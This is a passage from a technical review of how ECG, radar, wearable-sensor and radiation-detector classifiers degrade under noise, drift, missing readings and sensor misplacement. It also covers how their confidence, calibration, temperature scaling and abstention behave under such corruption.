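An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard clinical version has 12 channels, called leads. In *TRACE*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ten diagnostic models, including their own, on ten-second recordings from three public datasets. They corrupted the test recordings by adding random noise of $0.2\sigma$ to every lead, adding a slow wave of amplitude $1\sigma$ to all leads together, or setting two randomly chosen leads to zero. None of these corruptions was used in training.

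They scored the models with macro F1. For one class, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. The table shows the macro F1 scores of seven models on the PTB-XL dataset, in percent. The last column gives the mean of the three scores on corrupted data.

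| Model | Clean | Noise | Drift | Two leads lost | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 | 63.8 |
| ResNet1D | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| FCN | 71.9 | 71.8 | 27.6 | 62.1 | 53.8 |
| Inception1D | 71.9 | 70.9 | 45.8 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| MAE | 68.9 | 68.9 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| HeartLang | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 | 48.2 |

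These models score within 4 points of each other on clean recordings but up to 45 points apart under drift. ECGFounder ranks fifth of the seven on clean data and first under drift, but noise lowers its score more than any other model's. It was pretrained on over ten million recordings. That alone cannot explain its resistance to drift, because HeartLang was also pretrained on a large collection and did worst under drift.

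The damage is more uneven than the mean in the last column suggests. FCN's mean of 53.8 averages a score almost equal to its clean one with a far lower score under drift. How bad that lower score is depends on what a program could score without using the signal, which is less obvious for F1 than for accuracy. A recording in PTB-XL can belong to several of five diagnostic categories. If each category applied to a quarter of the recordings, a program that always reported all five would have an F1 of 40%. FCN, ResNet1D and HeartLang score well below that under drift.

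These results do not establish that drift is more harmful than noise in general. The drift had an SNR of 3 dB and the noise had an SNR of 14 dB, so the drift had over 12 times the power. Each corruption was also tested at only one severity, which gives a single point on each curve. The comparison between models is fair, but a single training run is weak evidence. For Inception1D, the standard deviation between training runs was 0.1 points for the clean score and 10.3 points for the score under drift.

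The effect of noise also depends on the dataset. Noise lowered Inception1D's score by one point on PTB-XL. On Georgia, another of the three datasets, the same noise lowered it from 61.0%, the third-best clean score of the ten models, to 47.9%, the worst noisy score.

Jia and colleagues added the drift after a filter that removes anything slower than 0.5 Hz. Their drift scores therefore apply to a device whose filter is missing or has failed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepArrhythmia* that a working filter can change the result completely. Their system uses a language model that receives the ECG signal, a picture of it and measurements taken from it. The system labels each heartbeat as normal or as one of three abnormal types. They tested it on 400 ten-second segments with 5,374 beats, at four levels of noise and of drift. The table gives accuracy and macro F1 in percent.

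| SNR | Accuracy, noise | Macro F1, noise | Accuracy, drift | Macro F1, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.8 | 56.1 | 84.8 | 56.1 |
| 24 dB | 84.6 | 55.3 | 84.8 | 56.3 |
| 18 dB | 84.9 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 55.7 |
| 12 dB | 84.1 | 54.1 | 84.4 | 54.8 |
| 6 dB | 82.0 | 48.7 | 84.3 | 54.1 |

Performance fell only gradually. Drift had little effect because the preprocessing removed most of it. Noise at 6 dB lowered accuracy by 2.8 points but macro F1 by 7.4 points, because the loss was concentrated in the abnormal beats. Accuracy alone therefore greatly understates the damage to the beats that a doctor most needs to find. The F1 score for ventricular beats, which start in the heart's lower chambers, fell from 84.8% to 75.5%, while the score for normal beats fell from 91.6% to 89.9%.

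The curve ends at 6 dB, before any clear breaking point, when the noise is still only about half as large as the signal's own variation. Li and colleagues also gave the system the heartbeat positions from the clean signal, whereas a working device has to find them in the noisy one. In a separate test of position errors, moving a detected beat by 6 to 30 samples lowered the F1 score for supraventricular beats, which start in the upper part of the heart, by about 26 points. A test in which noise also disturbed the beat detector would probably give a steeper curve.

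Older work found larger losses at similar noise levels. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) used ECGs from 2,678 people who had atrial fibrillation, ST depression or a healthy heart. They added noise recorded from people in earlier research, combining electrode movement, body motion and baseline wander at an SNR between 5 and 10 dB. They then converted the signals into scalograms, which show how the frequency content changes over time, or attractors, which show the shape of the waveform, and classified these images with an image network.

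The F1 scores of networks trained on clean signals fell from 0.79 to 0.65 with scalograms and from 0.70 to 0.53 with attractors. Baseline wander alone lowered the scores by only 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. The models and tasks differ too much from those of Li and colleagues to compare directly, but the type of noise may partly explain the difference in results. Electrode movement can produce bumps that look like heartbeats, which independent Gaussian noise rarely does.

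Venton and colleagues also trained networks on the noisy signals, and the results help to explain the losses. On noisy test signals, these networks scored 0.77 with scalograms and 0.65 with attractors. The noisy signals therefore still contained most of the evidence needed to classify them, but the networks trained on clean signals had not used it. However, at least for attractors, the noise-trained network did worse on clean signals, scoring 0.60 against 0.70 for the clean-trained one.

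### Radar

Radar can recognise activities without a worn sensor. Moving arms and legs shift the frequency of the reflected wave, and a micro-Doppler spectrogram shows these shifts over time as an image. *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* applies a set of corruptions to such images and compares common network architectures on two tasks, recognising activities indoors and recognising continuous activity in water.

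Every well-trained model was sensitive to corruption. Deeper convolutional networks were both more accurate and more robust than shallower ones, which suggests that the two qualities do not have to conflict. But they also overfitted to the background, learning features of the recording environment along with the movements. A corruption that leaves the background intact would not reveal this weakness. The researchers therefore warn that accuracy on a limited dataset may be a poor measure of a model.

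They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to make it fail. This improved robustness to the corruptions but slightly reduced accuracy. Combining it with data augmentation balanced accuracy and robustness. Siedel and colleagues had described the benefit of adversarial robustness for corruption robustness, and the reverse, as limited or selective, and there appears to be some benefit for radar.

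### Missing readings

In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed 5% to 30% of the readings from test signals in 64 public datasets, either as scattered points or as one continuous block. They filled the gaps by linear interpolation, then used the filled signals to test three classifiers trained on complete signals.

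The best of the three for each dataset averaged 81.5% balanced accuracy with scattered gaps and 70.4% with blocks. Both cases had the same number of missing readings, so the difference comes from how the gaps were arranged. None of the three was a deep neural network, though one, MiniRocket, applies thousands of fixed convolution filters and trains a linear classifier on the results.

Choosing a classifier on validation data with a different type of gap from the test data changed the choice in 35.5% of comparisons and lowered balanced accuracy by 1.14 points on average. The loss was practically zero with 5% of readings missing and 2.46 points with 30% missing. Most of it came from choosing on blocks and then testing on scattered gaps. MiniRocket was usually the best classifier for scattered gaps, but validation on blocks more often led to other choices. In the opposite direction, the average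 loss was 0.44 points, which could be due to chance. When the choice changed, the new choice was better 37% of the time.

Piatti, Cass and Turner (2025), in *Random Controlled Differential Equations*, removed 20% and 40% of readings at random from the test signals of 16 datasets, which include movement and ECG recordings. They too interpolated across the gaps. In all five of their models, the internal weights are random and fixed, and only the final layer is trained, so the results may not carry over to fully trained networks.

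| Model | Complete | 20% missing | 40% missing | Retention ratio at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-CDE | 71.3% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| RFSF-TRP | 70.1% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 0.95 |
| R-RDE | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.4% | 0.93 |
| RFSF-DP | 68.7% | 65.2% | 62.5% | 0.95 |
| R-CDE | 66.6% | 66.1% | 62.7% | 0.99 |

R-CDE has the best retention ratio at 20%, but RF-CDE is more accurate at every level, as in the invented example. R-CDE's ratio is high partly because it did little better than guessing on some tasks even with complete signals, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. On FingerMovements, a two-class dataset of brain recordings, it scored 51% with complete signals and at both levels of missing data.

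The ranking also changed at 40%. R-CDE rose from last place to second, though only 0.3 points separate second place from fourth. R-RDE fell from third to last. Piatti and colleagues had expected it to do well because its features are, in theory, robust to missing data. They suspect that the test signals were too short for this advantage to appear.

### What clean accuracy leaves open

In the ECG and missing-data tests, the models' accuracy ranking depended on the corruption, and a small lead on clean data was a poor predictor of their ranking on corrupted data. This can happen because models that use different features can give the same answers on clean data. Suppose one ECG model uses the height of each wave above the readings just before it, and another uses the absolute level. Both may score 72% on clean recordings, but a slow drift in the signal would reduce only the second model's accuracy.

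Clean accuracy is still of some use in choosing a model. The deeper radar networks were better on both clean and corrupted images, and RF-CDE led at every level of missing data. A model with a large lead on clean data can also stay ahead despite a steep decline, as Network A does. But a difference of one or two points is too small to decide between models when a likely fault can lower one model's accuracy by 40 points and another's by 5. The choice then depends on which faults will occur in the device's data and whether its filters remove them first.

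### From simulated to real faults

Researchers can check simulated faults against real ones for changes in how people wear a sensor, because a simple formula describes these changes and real recordings of them exist. Tang trained classifiers on a sensor from one side of the body and tested them on the matching sensor from the other side. The tests covered 62 people in five datasets, and no classifier was tested on a person whose data it was trained on. Mean accuracy was 44.2%, ranging from 22.2% to 67.5% across datasets.

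REFIT, the correction method that Tang proposes, picks from the 48 ways of reordering and reversing a sensor's three axes the one that best matches the training data in simple statistics, such as mean acceleration. It uses no labels. REFIT raised mean accuracy to 70.5%, and choosing the best of the 48 using labels would have given 75.1%. A change of axes therefore explains a large part of the real loss, which supports simulating the fault this way. The match is not exact, because no public dataset records the same people before and after they switch sides. The two sensors were therefore on different limbs, which may also move differently.

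A simulation of a mirrored sensor has to reverse the right axes for the device, or it will test a fault that the device never has. Mirroring reverses one accelerometer axis and the other two gyroscope axes, and which ones depends on the manufacturer's sensor layout. Tang used the pattern that suits four of the datasets to correct the fifth, which has a different layout, and accuracy fell to 36.3%, from 44.0% with no correction.

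In another recording, people took sensors off and put them back on. Each of 15 people attached three of nine sensors without guidance, and experimenters attached the other six. A classifier trained on correctly placed sensors scored 58.4% on people in its training data and 54.7% on new people, so little of the loss came from testing on new people. Recomputing the averages that the network uses for normalisation raised the score for new people to 80.8%. REFIT, which corrects the axes first, raised it to 95.5%.

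These shifts are hard to place on a severity scale. People wear a watch on the left or right wrist, and a strap can hold a box-shaped sensor in only 24 orientations. A curve that plots accuracy at each degree of rotation would mostly cover orientations in which nobody wears the sensor. It would be more useful for a loose strap, which can slip by any angle.

Moving to a different dataset can reduce accuracy far more than a single simulated fault. When Li and colleagues trained their ECG system on one dataset and tested it on another, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 55.4% in one case, whereas noise at 6 dB had lowered it by less than 3 points. Always answering "normal" would have scored about 86% on that second dataset. In another case, the system assigned too many beats to one abnormal class and scored only 9.4%. The datasets differ in equipment, leads, sampling rate and mix of heartbeats, and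 tests that vary only noise or drift don't cover all of these changes.

A synthetic curve can predict accuracy in use only together with an estimate of how often each severity occurs. If $p(s)$ is the share of windows with severity $s$, the expected accuracy is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,A(s)$$

Suppose one network scores 95% on clean windows and 90%, 70% and 45% at three increasing noise levels, while another scores 91%, 89%, 82% and 72%. On a benchmark that averages accuracy over the three noise levels, the second network scores higher (81% against 68%). But if 90% of the windows in daily use are clean and 5%, 4% and 1% are at the three noise levels, from lowest to highest, the first network is more accurate (93% against 90%).

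An engineer can estimate $p(s)$ for electronic noise by recording from devices that are lying still, but estimates for slipped straps or lost contact have to come from people wearing the device. The engineer can then check the whole calculation against a modest set of labelled recordings from real use. If measured accuracy is well below the calculated value, either the estimated shares are wrong or the test has left out an important fault or change of users.

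## When accuracy collapses and confidence stays high

A fall in accuracy does less harm if confidence falls with it, because a device can then discard the low-confidence windows or take another measurement. But some classifiers' confidence stays high as their accuracy falls. In a large test on radiation detector signals, accuracy fell almost to chance, and 44% of the network's high-confidence answers were wrong.

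### One pulse or two

A radiation detector produces an electrical pulse for each particle it registers. When particles arrive in quick succession, two pulses can overlap in one recording, called a trace, and the software has to work out whether the trace contains one pulse or two. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Fidelity and Confidence Reliability in Overlapped Radiation-Detector Pulse Analysis*, tested a publicly available neural network, SAEFit, on this task. They made each double pulse by adding two copies of a measured single pulse, after shifting them in time and changing their relative size. Each test condition had 224,000 traces, half with one pulse and half with two, so guessing would score 50%.

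On clean traces, the network scored 99.12%. The researchers then added Gaussian noise, an offset that was constant within each trace but varied between traces, or both. The table gives the noise level and the largest offset in units of the normalised signal.

| Condition | Noise | Offset | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.05 | None | 71.1% | 0.260 | 97.0% |
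| Mild, both | 0.03 | ±0.05 | 65.6% | 0.317 | 97.2% |
| Offset only | None | ±0.10 | 57.9% | 0.401 | 98.0% |
| Reference, both | 0.05 | ±0.10 | 56.0% | 0.418 | 97.8% |
| Strong, both | 0.08 | ±0.15 | 53.1% | 0.453 | 98.4% |

The offset did more damage than the noise. It adds the same number to every reading in a trace, so it leaves the shape of the signal unchanged and cannot hide a second pulse. The fall in accuracy from 99% to 58% is therefore a failure of the network. Noise may have hidden some of the smaller pulses, because one pulse could be as little as a tenth the size of the other.

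Hong and colleagues added both corruptions after normalisation and describe them as stress tests, not as a model of how any particular detector drifts. Software that subtracts each trace's own baseline would remove the offset before it reached the network.

Over the five conditions together, accuracy was 60.72% and ECE was 0.37. These two numbers set an upper limit on mean confidence. ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy without regard to sign, so the overall gap cannot be larger:

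$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \le \text{ECE}$$

Mean confidence was therefore at most 0.607 + 0.370, or about 98%. The last column of the table gives the same sum for each condition. These limits are calculated from the published accuracy and ECE, not measured. Mean confidence equals the limit if the network was overconfident in every bin, and is lower if it was underconfident in some.

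The NLL suggests that the true value was close to the limit. It averaged 4.54, while a program that gave each class a probability of one half would score 0.69. A correct answer from a two-class network adds at most 0.69, because the network gives the true class a probability of at least one half, so the 39% of answers that were wrong must have averaged between 10.5 and 11.6. For a typical wrong answer, the network gave the true class a probability between 1 in 105,000 and 1 in 36,000.

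A more direct measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of wrong answers among predictions with a confidence $c_i$ of at least $\rho$:

$$\text{error rate}(\rho) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i \ne y_i,\; c_i \ge \rho)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(c_i \ge \rho)}$$

Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.85, the error rate was 0.5% on clean traces and 43.6% under the reference corruption. The overall error rate under that corruption was 44.0%, so discarding every prediction below the threshold would have lowered it by less than half a percentage point. On clean traces, raising the threshold to 0.9999 cut the error rate among the remaining predictions to 0.007% and still kept 45% of the traces. Under the reference corruption, that rate stayed high across the whole range of thresholds.

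All results on corrupted traces come from a single trained network. Clean accuracy varied by only about a tenth of a point across five repeated training runs, but accuracy on corrupted traces could vary more. For example, the accuracy of the ECG network Inception1D varied far more between runs under drift than on clean recordings.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers often use temperature scaling to correct confidence, because it needs no retraining. With every logit divided by a positive temperature $T$, the softmax becomes

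$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. For the wrist classifier's logits of 4, 1 and −2, the confidence is 0.95 at a temperature of 1, 0.79 at 2 and 0.998 at 0.5. Temperature does not change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The engineer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples.

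This works well if the test data resemble those examples. Guo and colleagues lowered ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way for the 110-layer network on clean CIFAR-100 photographs. Methods with more adjustable parameters did no better on most of the study's image datasets.

Hong and colleagues fitted one temperature on clean traces and another on traces with the reference corruption, then applied each to the five corrupted test sets.

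| Temperature fitted on | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 60.72% | 0.370 | 4.54 |
| Clean traces | 60.72% | 0.370 | 4.67 |
| Corrupted traces | 60.72% | 0.114 | 0.636 |

The temperature fitted on clean traces was 0.973, below 1 because the network was slightly underconfident on them. Applying it to corrupted traces raised confidence that was already too high. NLL rose by 2.8%, the same proportion by which the temperature scaled up the logits, as expected if very confident mistakes made up nearly all of the loss.

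The temperature fitted on corrupted traces lowered ECE to between 0.10 and 0.13 in all five conditions. Only one of these conditions was used for fitting, but the other four were stronger, weaker or partial versions of the same corruption. Hong and colleagues say the effect under a different kind of shift is unknown.

This temperature must also lower confidence on clean traces, where the network is right 99% of the time. An engineer who wants good calibration on both clean and corrupted traces therefore needs a way to detect corruption.

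Even after this correction, the probabilities contain little information. Assigning each class a probability of one half would give an NLL of 0.693, only slightly worse than the corrected network's 0.636. Giving all of the network's answers the same confidence, 0.607, would give an NLL of 0.670. A user can see from the corrected probabilities that the network is doing little better than guessing, but 39% of its answers are still wrong.

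### Results on images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) had already found the same problem in image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, they tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers under 16 types of corruption at five strengths. Accuracy fell and ECE rose as the corruptions got stronger. With temperature scaling fitted on clean images, ECE was low under mild corruption and much higher under strong corruption, though still clearly lower than without scaling.

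Ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong corruption. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong corruption, so the advantage does not seem to come from size alone. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one, which may be too much for a watch.

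In recent image studies, a temperature fitted on clean data did little to keep models calibrated on corrupted images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images with added cloud. At the third severity level, temperature scaling raised the mean ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) refines the method. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the refined version had the lowest average ECE of the compared methods at every severity, but calibration error still rose steadily with severity for all of them.

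*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports a closer parallel to the detector result. The researchers fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from one dataset and applied them to X-rays from another. The fitted temperatures ranged from about 0.75 to 0.82. Applying them had a mixed effect on ECE but raised confidence in wrong diagnoses, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. An engineer should therefore check whether the fitted temperature is above 1 before relying on temperature scaling to guard against overconfidence.

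### When ECE falls with accuracy

Calibration error does not always rise when a signal gets worse. In *Reliability-aware multimodal sensor fusion for human motion monitoring with safety-constrained neurorobotic feedback*, Xu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a network to recognise eight phases of volleyball play, such as serving and blocking, from a combination of motion sensors, body pose, foot pressure, court position and physiological signals. All the data were simulated, and the test set had 200 windows from ten virtual players. The table gives noise in standard deviations of the standardised signal.

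| Test condition | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy minus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.870 | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Noise 0.10 | 0.880 | 0.451 | 0.429 |
| Noise 0.20 | 0.880 | 0.453 | 0.427 |
| Noise 0.35 | 0.835 | 0.414 | 0.421 |
| Motion sensors missing | 0.770 | 0.367 | 0.403 |
| Pose missing | 0.755 | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Motion sensors and pose missing | 0.545 | 0.132 | 0.413 |
| Physiology missing | 0.530 | 0.150 | 0.380 |

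Without the physiological signals, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.53 and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.15. The network therefore looks more trustworthy after losing a sensor if ECE is the only measure used.

The explanation is that the network was mostly underconfident on clean windows, which follows from the published figures. Let $o$ be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins and $u$ the part from underconfident ones, so that $o + u = 0.44$. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so $o$ cannot exceed the overall error rate of 0.13, and $u$ must be at least 0.31. Then

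$$\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence} = u - o \ge 0.31 - 0.13 = 0.18$$

Mean confidence on clean windows was therefore at most 0.69, well below the accuracy of 0.87. It could have been as low as 0.43 if every bin was underconfident.

If every bin was underconfident in all eight conditions, the last column of the table is the mean confidence. That column stays between 0.38 and 0.43 while accuracy ranges from 0.53 to 0.88. Its steadiness makes underconfidence in every bin plausible, though the published figures do not prove it. If so, confidence hardly changed when a sensor was lost, and ECE fell only because accuracy dropped towards confidence.

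Short training may explain the low confidence. With 600 training windows, batches of 128 and eight passes through the data, training updated the network's weights only about 40 times. Xu and colleagues also used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others, but their setting left the true class a target of 0.978, too high to explain a mean confidence below 0.7. They conclude that the network's scores are not suitable as calibrated probabilities.

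A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall share of each class is perfectly calibrated. Its NLL would still be worse than that of a calibrated classifier that used the signal.

### Abstention and risk-coverage curves

A classifier abstains when it withholds an answer because its confidence is too low. Coverage is the share of inputs it still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $A_\gamma$ contains the most confident predictions, up to a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, then

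$$\text{risk}(\gamma) = \frac{1}{|A_\gamma|}\sum_{i \in A_\gamma} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i \ne y_i)$$

A risk-coverage curve plots this risk at each coverage. If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, risk falls as coverage shrinks. In the invented wrist example, a confidence threshold of 0.9 cuts the risk from 17% to 5% on clean windows but leaves it at 50% on corrupted ones.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area is better. For the pulse detector, the area was 0.0009 on clean traces and 0.337 under the reference corruption. Much of this increase simply reflects the higher error rate. To separate the two effects, the area can be compared with two limits. If confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong, the expected area equals the overall error rate $r$. If every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, the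 area for a large test set is

$$r + (1 - r)\ln(1 - r)$$

Under the reference corruption, a useless ranking would give $r$ = 0.440 and a perfect one would give 0.116. The network's 0.337 is about a third of the way from useless to perfect, compared with about nine tenths on clean traces. Confidence was therefore still somewhat useful for ranking corrupted traces, although using a threshold of 0.85 took almost no advantage of this.

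Temperature scaling cannot improve this ranking for a two-class network. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, and temperature scaling divides every difference by the same number, which keeps them in the same order. At a higher temperature, fewer predictions pass a fixed threshold, so a device would abstain more often, but it would still discard the same predictions first.

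### What the errors cost

A missed illness and a false alarm have different consequences, but an error rate counts them equally. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, took these consequences into account for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The network received 25-second recordings from a wearable optical pulse sensor. The test set had 15,377 recordings from 24 people. The recordings were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and Bench added Gaussian noise at three levels.

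Bench first recalibrated the network with the Venn-Abers method, which uses held-out labelled examples to convert scores into probabilities. This reduced ECE on clean recordings from 0.087 to 0.059, but calibration worsened under noise because the method assumes that the held-out and test recordings come from the same distribution. The error rates below are calculated from Bench's counts, and the last column covers the half of the recordings with the highest confidence.

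| Noise | Missed cases | False alarms | Error rate, all | Error rate, confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,464 | 409 | 25.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 3,299 | 1,806 | 33.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.3 | 2,867 | 3,746 | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| 0.6 | 423 | 8,892 | 60.6% | 60.5% |

On clean recordings, discarding the less confident half of the predictions cut the error rate from 25% to 9%. At a noise level of 0.3, the more confident half had as high an error rate as the rest. Noise also changed the type of error. On clean recordings, most errors were missed cases of atrial fibrillation, but at a noise level of 0.6, the network labelled 93% of recordings as atrial fibrillation and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

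In Bench's cost model, a false alarm costs $690, for a confirmatory test and a visit to a physician. A missed case costs the patient's yearly risk of stroke multiplied by $44,929, which gives $1,123, $1,662 or $2,471 for the three levels of risk considered. If the probability of atrial fibrillation is $p$, the expected cost of raising an alarm is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FP}}$ and the expected cost of not raising one is $p\,C_{\text{FN}}$, where $C_{\text{FP}}$ and $C_{\text{FN}}$ are the costs of a false alarm and a missed case. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

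$$p \ge \frac{C_{\text{FP}}}{C_{\text{FP}} + C_{\text{FN}}}$$

For the patients at highest risk, this threshold is 0.22. If the probability of atrial fibrillation is 0.3, an alarm has an expected cost of $483, compared with $741 for no alarm, so the device should raise an alarm even though the patient probably doesn't have atrial fibrillation.

Bench compared two rules for discarding recordings. One discards those with the lowest confidence, and the other discards those with the highest expected cost and uses the lower alarm threshold. For each rule, Bench measured the area under a curve of actual cost against coverage. For the highest-risk patients, the cost-based rule reduced this area by 13% on clean recordings, 11% at a noise level of 0.1, 13% at 0.3 and less than 1% at 0.6. For the lowest-risk patients, it reduced the area by 3.5% on clean recordings but increased it by 0.5% at a noise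 level of 0.3.

More than half of the saving for the highest-risk patients came from the alarm threshold rather than from a better choice of recordings to discard. When both rules used a threshold of 0.5, the cost-based rule saved 5.5% on clean recordings and 5.0% at a noise level of 0.3. The expected costs are also accurate only if $p$ is. If noise raises $p$ for a healthy person, the formula underestimates the expected cost of an unnecessary alarm.

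The dollar amounts are only illustrative. Bench calls the cost model a toy because it counts a full year's stroke risk for every missed 25-second recording, although a wearable monitor would usually get another chance to detect the condition. The model also assigns no cost to discarded recordings, assuming that the device can repeat the measurement for almost no money. Repeating the measurement would not help if a faulty sensor caused the noise.

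### Other signs of uncertainty

Balditsyn and colleagues tested three warning signs other than confidence on a classifier that recognizes daily activities from phone and watch sensors. Each method marks a window of sensor data red if its score exceeds a threshold and green otherwise. Only 1% of scores on the validation data exceed that threshold.

- **Reconstruction loss.** A second network learns to fill in hidden parts of a signal. A large error suggests that the signal is unlike the training data.
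- **Distance.** The method groups the training windows into clusters, using the network's internal representation of them. It then measures how far a new window is from the nearest cluster.
- **Monte Carlo dropout.** The classifier processes the same window 100 times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. Large differences between the predictions indicate uncertainty.

A fourth method, the cascade, applies the other three in turn and marks a window red if any of them does. The researchers tested all four on an activity, a person and a dataset that were absent from training. The table shows how often the mark was appropriate, meaning green for a correct prediction or red for a wrong one.

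| Method | New activity | New person | New dataset | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 77.0% | 71.2% | 54.7% | 79.6% |
| Distance | 70.2% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20.9% | 73.9% | 39.9% | 80.6% |
| Cascade | 78.5% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 78.7% |

The best single method was different for each type of shift. The differences between methods were small for the new person and large for the other two shifts. The new activity was running, and the classifier had no class for it, so every prediction was wrong and should have been marked red. Monte Carlo dropout marked 79% of the running windows green.

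The cascade doesn't require guessing which shift will occur, and it was clearly the best method on the new dataset. But the scores need to be compared with a baseline that marks every window green. Balditsyn and colleagues report that the classifier's accuracy on validation data is above 95%, so this baseline would also score above 95% there, compared with about 80% for their methods. For the new person and the new dataset, the baseline score is the classifier's accuracy on those windows.

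The experiment also did not include added noise, drift or lost channels. Since the best method changed with the type of shift, an engineer who wants a warning of these faults would have to test the methods on signals that contain them.

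## Why a network can stay confident on corrupted input

Confidence depends only on the differences between a network's class scores. Corrupting the input can enlarge those differences, even while destroying the evidence for the right class, or shrink them. A classifier with a single input number shows both effects.

### A classifier with one input

Suppose two classes are equally common. Clean readings from the lower class have the value $x = -1$ and clean readings from the upper class have the value $x = +1$. The network's score margin, which is the upper class's score minus the lower class's, is $4x$. With two classes, the softmax gives

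$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4|x|}}$$

so every clean reading gets the right class with a confidence of 0.982. Now a calibration fault adds an offset $b$ to every reading.

| Offset $b$ | Confidence, lower class | Confidence, upper class | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.750 | Lower class tied |
| 2 | 0.982 | Above 0.9999 | 0.991 | 50% |
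| 3 | 0.9997 | Above 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 50% |

At an offset of 1, the lower class sits on the boundary between the classes. At larger offsets, the network gets every lower-class reading wrong, and its confidence in those wrong answers rises back to the clean level and then exceeds it. Accuracy ends at 50%, with mean confidence higher than on clean data. A tester who tried only offsets of 0 and 3 would miss the drop in confidence between them.

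Other kinds of input corruption affect the same network's confidence and accuracy differently. If a fault sets every reading to zero, confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the network is perfectly calibrated. If the sensor loses three quarters of its gain, the margins shrink to ±1 and confidence falls to 0.73, but every answer is still right, so the network is underconfident. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers accuracy to 84% and mean confidence to 0.92. With a standard deviation of 10, accuracy falls to 54%, but mean confidence rises back to 0.986, just above its level on clean input.

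The network's confidence also depends on the value used to fill a lost channel. Zero is the mean of a standardised channel, so filling with zero after standardisation puts the input on this network's decision boundary. Filling with a raw zero before standardisation can put the input far from the boundary. On an accelerometer axis with a mean of 1 g and a standard deviation of 0.3 g, a raw zero becomes −3.3, and the network above would predict the lower class with a confidence above 0.99999.

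This can happen even to a well-trained network. If the readings of each class scatter around −1 and +1 with a variance of 0.5, the true log odds of the upper class are exactly $4x$. The network's probabilities are then correct for every clean reading, but the offset still has the same effect.

### Distance from a boundary

In a deep network, the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the earlier layers derive from the input. For two classes with weight vectors $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$, the distance of a feature vector from the boundary between them is

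$$\frac{|\text{margin}|}{\|\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2\|}$$

Confidence rises with the distance between an input's features and the decision boundary. It does not depend on how close the features are to those of any training example, so an input unlike the training data can still get high confidence if its features are far from the boundary.

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) count the directions in feature space along which a change can go undetected by confidence in ViT-B/16, an image network with 768 features. At any given input, confidence responds to small changes along one direction, and small changes along the other 767 have no first-order effect on it. The responsive direction differs from input to input, so the result is local. It also doesn't show that the other directions contain a useful warning.

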